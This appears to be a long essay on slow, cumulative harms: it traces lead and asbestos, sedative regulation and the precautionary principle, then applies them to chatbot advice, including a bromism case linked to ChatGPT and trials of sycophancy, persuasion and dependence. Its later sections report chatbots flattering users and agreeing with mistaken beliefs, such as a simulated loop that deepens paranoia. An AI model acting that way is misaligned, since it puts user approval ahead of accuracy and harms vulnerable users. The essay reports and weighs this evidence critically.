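Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. He also objected that people might have adapted to the extra lead. This was a serious objection, because high levels alone do not prove harm. Patterson replied that a few thousand years was too short for humans to adapt. That was a reason to expect harm, but the argument still needed evidence from people.

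#### Needleman's children

Herbert Needleman supplied some of that evidence himself, so he was not a neutral historian of this dispute. Milk teeth store lead, so the amount in them reflects a child's cumulative exposure. His 1979 paper, *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead*, compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. None had obvious lead poisoning. The high-lead children did worse on tests of intelligence, language and attention, and 39 other factors did not explain the differences. Teachers also rated the classroom behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth Needleman's team had analysed, and reported more problems in children with more lead in their teeth.

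Bellinger and colleagues later followed children from infancy. After adjustment for other differences, children with 10 micrograms more lead per decilitre of blood at age two scored 5.8 IQ points lower at age ten. The exact figure is uncertain, because the confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 9.9 points and lead at other ages showed no clear link with the scores. But the study, like Needleman's, linked more lead to lower scores.

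Such studies measure the gap between more and less exposed children, not the whole loss. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood between 1976 and 1980, so there were almost no children with low exposure to compare the rest with. Average IQ scores could not reveal the whole loss either, because test-makers set the average for children at the time to 100. If lead had lowered every child's performance equally, the average would still have been 100.

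### Where the missing comparison can come from

Rose's argument applies only to comparisons within a uniformly exposed population, and he recommended looking at other places and times instead. Almost everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, and within Scotland its softness was unrelated to deaths from heart disease. Across the whole of Britain, where the water varies, towns with softer water had more of these deaths. Those towns may also differ in diet, smoking and income, so the pattern is a reason to investigate the water but doesn't prove that it causes the deaths.

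Patterson could compare lead across centuries because layers of Greenland ice preserve a dated record of what fell from the air. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote Californian mountain also had the same mix of isotopes, unlike lead that had settled on the sea floor in prehistoric times. The isotopes showed where the lead came from without a comparison group of unexposed people.

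The phase-out of leaded petrol was a dechallenge across whole countries, because it removed a suspected cause and let researchers see whether the effect declined. The United States began its phase-out in 1975, partly to protect children and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. According to Needleman, the average blood lead level in American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. In *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022) found that blood lead fell on every continent with data as countries removed lead from petrol. Algeria was the last country to finish, in 2021.

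Some of the fall in blood lead had other causes. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead dropped between 1978 and 1984 while the amount of lead in petrol stayed the same. In Mumbai, blood lead hardly changed as the concentration in petrol halved, but people were burning about twice as much petrol, so the total amount of lead had not fallen. Together, the results from the countries leave little doubt that petrol was a major source. Showing that the lead harmed people takes separate studies, like Needleman's.

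Even when everybody uses a product, some people use it more than others, so researchers can compare heavy users with light ones. Patterson told a Senate committee in 1966 that city dwellers had about 17 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood and people outside cities about 11. This kind of comparison works well if harm keeps rising with the dose, as it seems to for lead. But if a small amount does all the damage, the comparison will show no difference between heavy and light users.

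People usually choose how much they use a product, so reverse causation and confounding by indication are problems here too. Even though children did not choose to breathe exhaust fumes, Needleman's team had to account for family circumstances, because poorer families often lived nearer to heavy traffic. Lonely adults can choose to spend more hours with a chatbot, so finding that heavy users are lonelier than light users would not show that the chatbot made them lonelier.

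A chatbot with a billion users could also raise the rate of something as common as loneliness by a fifth of a percentage point without any doctor noticing. Its maker can create the comparison group that nobody could create for petrol, by withholding a feature from randomly chosen users. This trial has to run while some people can still go without the feature, and it will miss any effect that reaches the comparison group through friends and colleagues who have it.

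## Warnings that were known and not acted on

A product can keep causing harm long after the harm is discovered, as bromides did because they stayed on sale. Delay can come from ignorance or inaction, and an acceptance lag can involve both, because some people know about the danger while others doubt it or have never heard of it. Further studies add little once experts agree on the cause.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contains 14 histories of delayed action, including those of asbestos, benzene and DES. The editors chose well-known hazards that experts understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. They asked the authors of each chapter four questions:

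1. When did the first credible scientific warning appear?
2. What did regulators and others do, or fail to do?
3. What were the costs and benefits, and who bore them?
4. What could future decision-makers learn?

A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke, along with unsettled subjects such as mobile phones. The editors chose the topics with help from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. *Late lessons* concluded from the health cases that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that businesses had often been slow or obstructive.

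The first volume ends with twelve lessons, most of them about gathering and using information. Governments should pay for long-term monitoring, listen to workers and other lay people, check how products are used in practice, compare alternatives and keep regulators independent. The last lesson is to act on "reasonable grounds for concern" instead of waiting for more analysis. The European Environment Agency also distinguishes known risks from ignorance, though one product can involve both. It treats asbestos as a known risk from 1965, but says that before 1959 nobody could have allowed for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

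### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, describes what happened next.

In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said nine people he had worked with in the carding room had died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that employers now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. The same year, a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos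 textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

Two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, published the first health survey of asbestos workers in 1930. They studied 363 workers and found that about a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate was 66% among those employed for 20 years or more and zero among those employed for less than four years. The true rates were probably higher, because the survey left out people who had already quit because of illness.

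Britain introduced asbestos dust controls, medical checks and compensation in 1931. The controls applied only to parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had prosecuted only two cases by 1968. The controls did not protect people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers. In the United States, Irving Selikoff examined 392 such workers with at least 20 years' exposure and reported in 1964 that 339 of them had asbestosis.

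By then doctors had linked asbestos to two cancers as well. The table gives approximate dates for Britain, which banned all asbestos in 1999.

| Disease | First credible warning | General agreement | Warning to agreement | Agreement to ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asbestosis | 1898 | 1930 | 32 years | 69 years |
| Lung cancer | 1935 | 1955 | 20 years | 44 years |
| Mesothelioma | 1960 | 1964 | 4 years | 35 years |

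The link between asbestos and lung cancer was known by 1955 at the latest, when Richard Doll published a study of Rochdale workers with at least 20 years' exposure to asbestos. Their risk of lung cancer was ten times normal. The British government took another 30 years to accept lung cancer caused by asbestos for compensation, and then only in people who also had asbestosis. Experts were convinced of the link with mesothelioma faster because the disease is so rare. In South Africa, doctors found earlier asbestos exposure in 45 of 47 cases, including people who had played on waste dumps as children.

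Experts agreed more quickly about each new asbestos disease, but European imports of asbestos kept rising until the mid-1970s. Tighter limits and substitutes then reduced exposure well before the ban, so the last column overstates how long people went unprotected. Asbestosis is a slow harm in the strict sense because it usually takes ten or more years of exposure. Mesothelioma can follow a few months of exposure, though it takes about 40 years on average to appear.

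#### Why the evidence always seemed out of date

Murray was the first of many to say that conditions had improved. Suppose a disease takes 25 years to appear. A study done in 1955 measures the effect of the dust workers breathed in 1930, and the company can answer, perhaps truthfully, that its factory is much cleaner now. The effect of the 1955 dust becomes clear in 1980, when the factory is cleaner still. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

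Cleaner air should reassure people only if the remaining risk is known. Britain set a new limit on asbestos dust in 1969. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that one in ten workers would get asbestosis at that level.

Healthy retired workers also made asbestos seem safer than it was. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers pointed to the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party, a group that excluded those who had died of asbestos disease. Deane had warned against judging the danger by survivors in 1898 and had asked for mortality statistics.

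### Who has to prove what

Britain's Factory Department looked at asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. If a regulator has to prove harm, a product stays in use as long as nobody does the research, whereas a maker who has to prove safety can't sell the product without that research. The burden of proof therefore matters most when little is known, as is usual with slow harms.

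Whether a warning is acted on also tends to depend on whether the product is already on sale. In hearings between 1969 and 1977, US senators discussed non-prescription sedatives and sleeping aids that had reached the market before a 1962 law required proof that drugs worked. The committee's chairman, Gaylord Nelson, repeatedly asked why they were on sale. According to Forbes, no witness knew of a study proving that they relieved tension or brought on sleep as advertised.

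Some studies suggested that non-prescription sedatives did not work. Karl Rickels found that Compoz, advertised as the best-selling one, relieved simple nervous tension no better than aspirin or a placebo. Anthony Kales found that Sominex did nothing for insomniacs. Louis Lasagna replied that similar studies had also failed to show any benefit from secobarbital, a strong prescription sedative that undoubtedly worked for many people. If so, such studies could not prove that a weaker sedative was useless.

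The evidence was thus inconclusive, and the outcome depended on who had to produce better evidence. The FDA wanted to give makers of some ingredients three more years, and Nelson objected. He argued that the law already required substantial proof and that the makers showed no sign of having any.

At the 1977 hearings, the cancer researcher William Lijinsky said methapyrilene, another ingredient of these products, might cause cancer. In 1978 the FDA proposed to end its use in them, and in May 1979 the National Cancer Institute called it a potent carcinogen in animals in an interim report. The makers announced a recall the following month. Animal results do not always apply to people, so the drug may not have harmed its users. But they had taken a possible carcinogen for years without good evidence that it helped them.

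Chatbots likewise came into wide use before anyone could have studied how years of their advice affect people. If critics must prove harm first, the advice will continue unchanged while they gather the evidence.

### Profit and divided responsibility

Asbestos companies had data that outsiders needed. When Selikoff could not get a manufacturer's records, he used trade union files instead. Directors of Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, commissioned Doll's study and then tried to suppress its findings. Later, outsiders could not use Merck's trials of rofecoxib in time because Merck had not published them.

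Turner's profits peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965, while the widow of a worker with asbestosis could receive as little as £1 a week in compensation from the company. In 1994 the company arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims. Latency makes such costs easy to ignore. A company that can earn 8% a year on its money needs to set aside only about £100 today to pay a £1,000 bill due in thirty years, and its present managers will probably have retired by then. Governments face a similar temptation. The European Environment Agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and easy to attribute, while the costs of inaction come later and are spread among many people.

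Responsibility can also be so divided that nobody acts. Witnesses at the Senate hearings blamed several groups for the overuse of sedatives and similar drugs. Manufacturers advertised the drugs for everyday worries, patients then asked for them, and busy doctors prescribed them. Medical journals tolerated misleading advertisements because the profession had come to depend on the industry's money. Each group could reasonably say the others were also at fault.

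### Why researchers study the same hazards

Much research concerns hazards that scientists already know well, so more research would not necessarily shorten the detection lag. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, Philippe Grandjean reports a count of articles published from 2000 to 2009 in 78 journals of toxicology, environmental science and public health. Lead appeared in 8,926 of them and mercury in 4,399. The ten most-studied substances were all metals, counting arsenic as one.

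Grandjean's team then looked up 13 chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency had listed in 2006 as widely produced and urgently needing data. Together they had 352 article links over the decade, about 4% of the number for lead, and five had none. The listing made little difference, since the numbers were much the same in 2010 and 2011.

Several incentives keep researchers studying chemicals they already know. Universities reward long publication lists, and a laboratory with standard equipment can produce enough results on lead for a paper in about a week. A new chemical may require new instruments and years of work on methods. Funders find it easier to judge a proposal on a known hazard, and professors train students in their own specialities. Grandjean, who has published many papers on lead and mercury, admits that he has contributed to this pattern.

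Some of this research was useful. Opponents of controls on lead and mercury cited the remaining doubts as a reason for delay, so researchers had to resolve them, and some studies led to discoveries that apply to other substances. A count of articles cannot separate these studies from needless repetition. Even so, the gap is so large that researchers are probably missing harms from chemicals that hardly anyone studies.

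### The argument for acting early

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against serious threats before they have proof. One version, which the University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle* reproduces, also puts the burden of proving safety on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to slow harms, the argument runs:

1. Early evidence makes it reasonably likely that a product does serious harm, without proving it.
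2. Proof will take years, and people will go on using the product in the meantime.
3. Governments can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but they cannot undo the injuries.
4. The harm expected from waiting is greater than the loss expected from acting.
5. Therefore governments should act before they have proof.

The fourth premise does most of the work, and it can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that the warning is right. Let H be the harm that acting now would prevent if the product is dangerous, after subtracting any benefits lost, and let C be the loss from restricting it if it is harmless. Acting is better on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

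p > C / (C + H).

The table applies this to two imaginary drugs, with gains and losses in the same arbitrary units.

| | Sedative for everyday nervousness | Drug that controls epilepsy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net harm prevented if the warning is right (H) | 100 | 100 |
| Loss if the warning is wrong (C) | 5 | 300 |
| Probability needed to justify withdrawal | 5% | 75% |

A 20% chance that the warning is right would justify withdrawing the sedative but not the epilepsy drug. Seguin drew much the same distinction in 1877, when he objected to bromide for nerves but kept prescribing it for epilepsy. A milder measure, such as a limit on the dose, usually takes less away from patients and so needs less evidence.

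Japan halted clioquinol sales early, on much weaker evidence than scientists normally demand before they accept a claim. Shrader-Frechette argues in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences* that scientists' caution suits pure science, where the main concern is to avoid false claims, but that which error to avoid depends on whether people's welfare is at stake. Japan's decision fits this reasoning.

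### Hindsight and lost benefits

Old warnings look clearer in hindsight. Deane listed asbestos as one of four dangerous dusty trades, and Murray had one patient's unconfirmed account of nine deaths. This evidence could not have justified a ban in 1906, but it was a good reason to check the deaths, which would have taken little effort. The excuse that the danger is clear only in hindsight is much weaker after the 1930 survey and hardly holds after 1964. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that if the Dutch had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, they would have avoided about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace is a campaign group, so the figure is best treated as a rough guide.

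Restrictions can also take away something useful. Asbestos slowed fires and made brakes safer, and in 1967 the *Lancet* called it "often irreplaceable" and said a complete ban would be ludicrous. Yet many American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s substitutes existed for most uses. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow spread of substitutes partly on industry cartels and partly on the low price of asbestos, which did not include the cost of the disease it caused.

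The objection is stronger where no good substitute exists. Nitrites in cured meat can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 American regulators reduced the danger without a ban by lowering the permitted amount and requiring an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Similarly, Lasagna told the senators that someone with mild insomnia who insisted on a pill was better off with a weak non-prescription one than with an addictive prescription drug.

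A bigger problem is that the editors of the "Late lessons" volumes chose hazards already known to be real, and many contributors had spent years working against them. Greenberg, for example, helped to set up Britain's first register of mesothelioma cases. The histories may still be accurate, but they cannot show how often early warnings prove right. If 14 warnings out of 20 do, governments should usually act on them, but if only 14 out of 2,000 do, acting on all of them would take many harmless products off the market.

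### How many alarms were false

For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and found none they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, most of them from a few books. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

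| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| No regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

All four false alarms were in the United States. The government planted extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and was slow to allow the irradiation of food. The most harmful was the 1976 swine flu campaign, which vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. That suggests 200 to 400 cases, most of them due to the vaccine. Ending the campaign could not undo these injuries, so the third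 premise of the argument for acting early does not always hold.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticised the original version of their review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for calling many uncertain risks real. Cox objected, for example, that the review treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and counted the lack of a known safe level as a reason to call a risk real. With such criteria, even a nonexistent risk could pass as real.

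The definition also keeps the count low. A regulator may restrict a product on reasonable suspicion, but the case counts as a false alarm only if there is strong evidence that the product is safe. Such evidence is hard to get. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The definition also excludes alarms on which no regulator acted. It leaves out the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, which pregnant women lost because its maker withdrew it. It also leaves out the MMR vaccine, which many British parents refused after a false alarm about autism, because regulators never restricted it.

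Even if all 28 "real" verdicts are correct, the share of false alarms depends heavily on the unsettled cases. False alarms make up 4 of the 32 cases with a clear verdict, or about 13%. If the restrictions in all 32 unsettled cases proved needless, the share would be 36 of 64, or 56%. Neither figure applies to precaution in general, because critics had picked these cases as the worst examples of it. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

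To find out how often early warnings are right, researchers would have to list every credible warning from a given year, including the forgotten ones, and follow them for decades. Acting early can sometimes be justified without knowing this rate. At the 5% threshold for the imaginary sedative, withdrawal would be justified even if nine out of ten warnings were wrong.

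## Whether repeated AI advice does cumulative harm

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he did not report taking any medicines or supplements. A standard test put his blood chloride at 126 millimoles per litre, far above the normal upper limit of 108, although his sodium was normal.

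The doctors also looked at his anion gap, which is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels. It is usually positive, but his was 141 − 126 − 36, or −21, which suggested that the chloride reading was wrong. The test had counted bromide as chloride, as standard tests did in the 1920s. After consulting a poison control centre, the doctors settled on bromism as the most likely cause. A test for bromide itself eventually found 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

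Within a day of admission, the man was hallucinating and tried to escape. The doctors detained him and gave him an antipsychotic. He did not explain what he had been taking until he improved. He had read that table salt was unhealthy, noticed that all the advice concerned sodium, and decided to cut out chloride as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His psychosis faded over three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after discharge he was still well without the antipsychotic.

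Nobody knows what ChatGPT wrote, because the doctors never obtained the conversation. Judging by the dates, they think the man used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The man's own question may have been different, and the doctors think the swap he read about was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) states that AI recommended the swap, which goes further than the evidence. In response to Live Science, for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, pointed to its terms of use, which tell people not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice.

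The *Psychiatric Times* article adds that any psychiatrist would ask whether a man who distils his own water had earlier paranoid tendencies. Such tendencies might have led him to try the experiment, a form of reverse causation, but they would not explain the bromide in his blood or why he recovered after he stopped taking it.

If bromide has a 12-day half-life, a 60-kilogram person who took about 3 grams of sodium bromide a day would eventually reach 1,700 milligrams per litre. The first day's dose would produce a level of only about 95, well below the toxic range. This man may have needed less, because he had given up salt, which helps the body clear bromide. The bromide therefore accumulated, and the case shows that a chatbot's reply can help start a habit that does slow harm. It isn't evidence that advice accumulates, because the advice may have consisted of a single exchange.

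### What a dose of advice would be

Advice has no unit of dose comparable to the milligrams of bromide that a doctor can add up. Researchers could count conversations, minutes, suggestions or suggestions that the user acted on, and each measure would rank users differently. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, counted suggestions relative to the length of the conversation. The chatbot made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even when people were only chatting about their hobbies, so it is hard to find a chatbot user who has received none.

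In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) distinguished "dose", how strongly a chatbot behaves in a certain way, from "exposure", how often a person talks to it. A count of conversations mixes up the two. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) prefer to look at the whole interaction trajectory, which is the sequence of a person's exchanges with the system and the changes in the person that accompany them. This is the most complete measure but the hardest to collect, because a chat log does not record how the user understood a reply or what a friend said about it afterwards.

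*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42% of a persuasive conversation's effect on political opinions remained a month later. If the effect faded the way bromide leaves the body, its half-life would be 20 to 24 days, and daily conversations would eventually have at least 30 times the effect of one. Nobody's opinion could move that far on a percentage scale. So an effect can last for weeks without repeated doses adding up.

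AI advice might do slow harm in at least five ways. One depends on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or goes against the users' interests.

| Route | What would build up | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An error acted on daily | The consequences of the action | Eating sodium bromide for three months |
| Beliefs reinforced by sycophancy | Confidence in a mistaken belief | A user becomes surer every week that colleagues are plotting |
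| Dependence and displaced company | Attachment to the chatbot, distance from people | A widower stops ringing his friends |
| Lost skill | Lack of practice | A student never drafts an argument alone |
| One bias shared by many users | Small effects across a population | Millions of people lean towards the same kind of mortgage |

### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues argue that current safety work tends to miss such harms. They define trajectory neglect as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because assessors concentrate on catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Their example is someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each time, the assistant acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time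 would pass them all. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep confirming the same story.

They give three reasons why this kind of harm is hard to see. A gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no record that anyone can copy and inspect, as they could a dangerous answer. A user's isolation may be the reason they use the assistant rather than a result of using it. Finally, researchers have to decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average may hide a minority who are worse off.

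Li and colleagues conclude that a system cannot be assumed safe for sustained use because testers found nothing wrong with a sample of its replies. This is right, just as the safety of a single dose of bromide is little evidence that daily use is safe. But their thesis also claims that people are underestimating these harms, which requires that the harms exist, and they offer little evidence of that. They acknowledge that their comparison with social media identifies mechanisms to investigate, and that a change in a user is not automatically an injury, since people often seek advice in order to change.

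The main objection they consider is that long studies are expensive and may delay useful products. They reply that a tool for one narrow task needs less evidence than a persistent personal adviser. That rule is sensible, but few popular chatbots would qualify for the lower standard, because a general-purpose chatbot acts as a personal adviser whenever someone asks it about a decision such as whether to leave their husband.

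### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Chatbots change every few months, whereas a gram of potassium bromide had the same effect in 1957 as in 1857. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing an interest in the user's life. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. Somebody who has used the same app for three years has in effect used several products, and by the time a two-year study of one model ends, few people will still use that model. Most trials of personal advice used models from 2024, which are several generations behind the current ones. However, a company can change a harmful model for all its users at once, as OpenAI did when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

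Chatbot replies, unlike a 60-grain dose of bromide, also differ between users. Two people who describe the same quarrel may get opposite advice, depending on their wording and on what the system has stored about them. A stronger dose doesn't always have more effect either. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became most attached to moderately friendly models, and the friendliest put some of them off.

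Unlike a second dose of bromide, a second AI reply can correct the first. If the man who ate sodium bromide had asked a chatbot why he had acne and felt unsteady, and had mentioned his diet, a good answer might have led him to stop the experiment in the first month. This works only if the user asks again and the model doesn't simply agree with what the user already believes.

Benefits can also build up. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to keep a budget may save money for years. Even where a harm is real, the test is whether the person ends up worse off than they would have been with their next best source of advice. That source might be a sensible sister or a bad website, and many people would have no other advice.

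### How often people act on AI advice

Luettgau and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice. The share stayed above 60% even when the advice was hard to reverse or had serious consequences.

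But 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, which suggests that many people were reporting trivial changes or telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did. Participants decided whether to donate money after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. People may have firmer habits about charity than about a new health worry, but the result is still a reason not to take the 75.6% at face value.

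Luettgau's team used a filter to remove harmful replies before anyone saw them. They later checked the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one of these. If every conversation independently carried that same risk, 97% of people who had one conversation a day would see a potentially harmful reply within a year. The real share is probably lower, because risky questions are likely to come from a minority of users.

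Repeatedly taking AI advice is, strictly speaking, a small risk taken many times. Someone who crosses a busy road every day is more likely to be hit within a year than within a week, although nothing builds up in their body. An error leads to slow harm when the user makes a habit of following it, as the man who took sodium bromide did.

The trial found no lasting effect on wellbeing. The advice group felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. In each group, about 6 to 8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. Participants who followed the advice ended up feeling better than those who did not, but they chose whether to follow it, and people who are ready to change their lives may both take advice and feel better. The same pattern appeared among those who had only discussed hobbies.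 Each person had only one conversation, so the trial could not detect a cumulative effect.

One result suggests that a chatbot's influence might grow as it gathers personal details about the user. When the model had such details, the share of users who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. A chatbot with memory collects more of them with every conversation.

### Agreement and belief

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe how a chatbot and a user might make each other's beliefs more extreme. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and because people like to be agreed with, the chatbots learn to agree. Suppose a user describes a vague suspicion about a colleague. The chatbot treats it as reasonable,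 so the user becomes more confident and comes back with a stronger version, which then influences the chatbot's next reply. A user with few friends may have nobody else to question the suspicion.

To test the idea, they simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot whose manner ranged from paranoid to inquisitive. Over ten turns, paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. This is reasonable evidence about GPT-4o-mini, but very weak evidence about people. If a model tends to go along with whatever it is told, two copies of it will naturally become more alike as they talk, whereas a person may get bored or end the conversation.

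In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The results cover 1,364 of them. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

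Among users of the sycophantic version, certainty in their own views stayed flat or fell slightly. It should have risen steadily if the feedback loop worked in most people. These users were no more certain than users of the neutral version and just as willing to admit they might be wrong. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more.

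These results are evidence against the loop as a description of ordinary users over three weeks. They are weaker evidence about the cases that worry psychiatrists. The chatbots in the trial kept no memory between sessions, which removes part of the mechanism, and severe harm could also be too rare for the trial to catch. Even if all 1,364 people had used the sycophantic version, there would have been about an even chance of seeing no case of a harm that affects one user in 2,000. That rate would mean 350,000 people among the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had when Dohnány and colleagues were writing.

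Dohnány and colleagues think people with psychosis are at greater risk, because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Two of them also say they have seen such dynamics in patients at British clinics. Reverse causation is an obvious worry here, since someone in the early stages of mania may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania.

Sycophancy is also popular. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions unlabelled, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say theirs gave the most useful advice. Bromide had a similar commercial advantage, because patients felt better soon after taking it.

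### Dependence and displaced company

Kirk and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether people become dependent on AI. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set the model's friendliness at one of five levels, from cold and formal to warm and chatty, by adjusting its internal calculations. They randomly assigned both the friendliness level and the topic of conversation, which was either personal matters or politics.

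At the first session, users rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the friendly versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Friendliness had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

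Whether any effect built up over time is less clear. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. Friendliness made no difference to their wish for AI companionship. The contrast with the first trial could be due to repetition or recency, because the single-conversation group had a month to forget the chatbot, while the others had used it until the end. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to question both groups the same number of days after their last conversation.

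Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. Alone, this figure is weak evidence, because about a quarter of people would have shown the same pattern if everyone's ratings of wanting and liking had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between the assigned groups is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the friendly version was also used for personal conversations. The friendly version therefore affected how people rated a chatbot after four weeks, but the effect falls far short of addiction.

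In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different types of conversation. Over four weeks, the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. In the updated report, none of these assignments significantly affected the outcomes, which included loneliness and time spent with other people, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

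Dohnány and colleagues cite this link as evidence of harm. Li and colleagues point out that participants chose how much they used the chatbot, so loneliness could have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not fully solve the problem, because someone whose relationship ended in the second week might then both become lonelier and chat more. For now, the randomised comparisons deserve more weight, but they compared one kind of chatbot use with another, so they cannot show the effect of using a chatbot rather than none.

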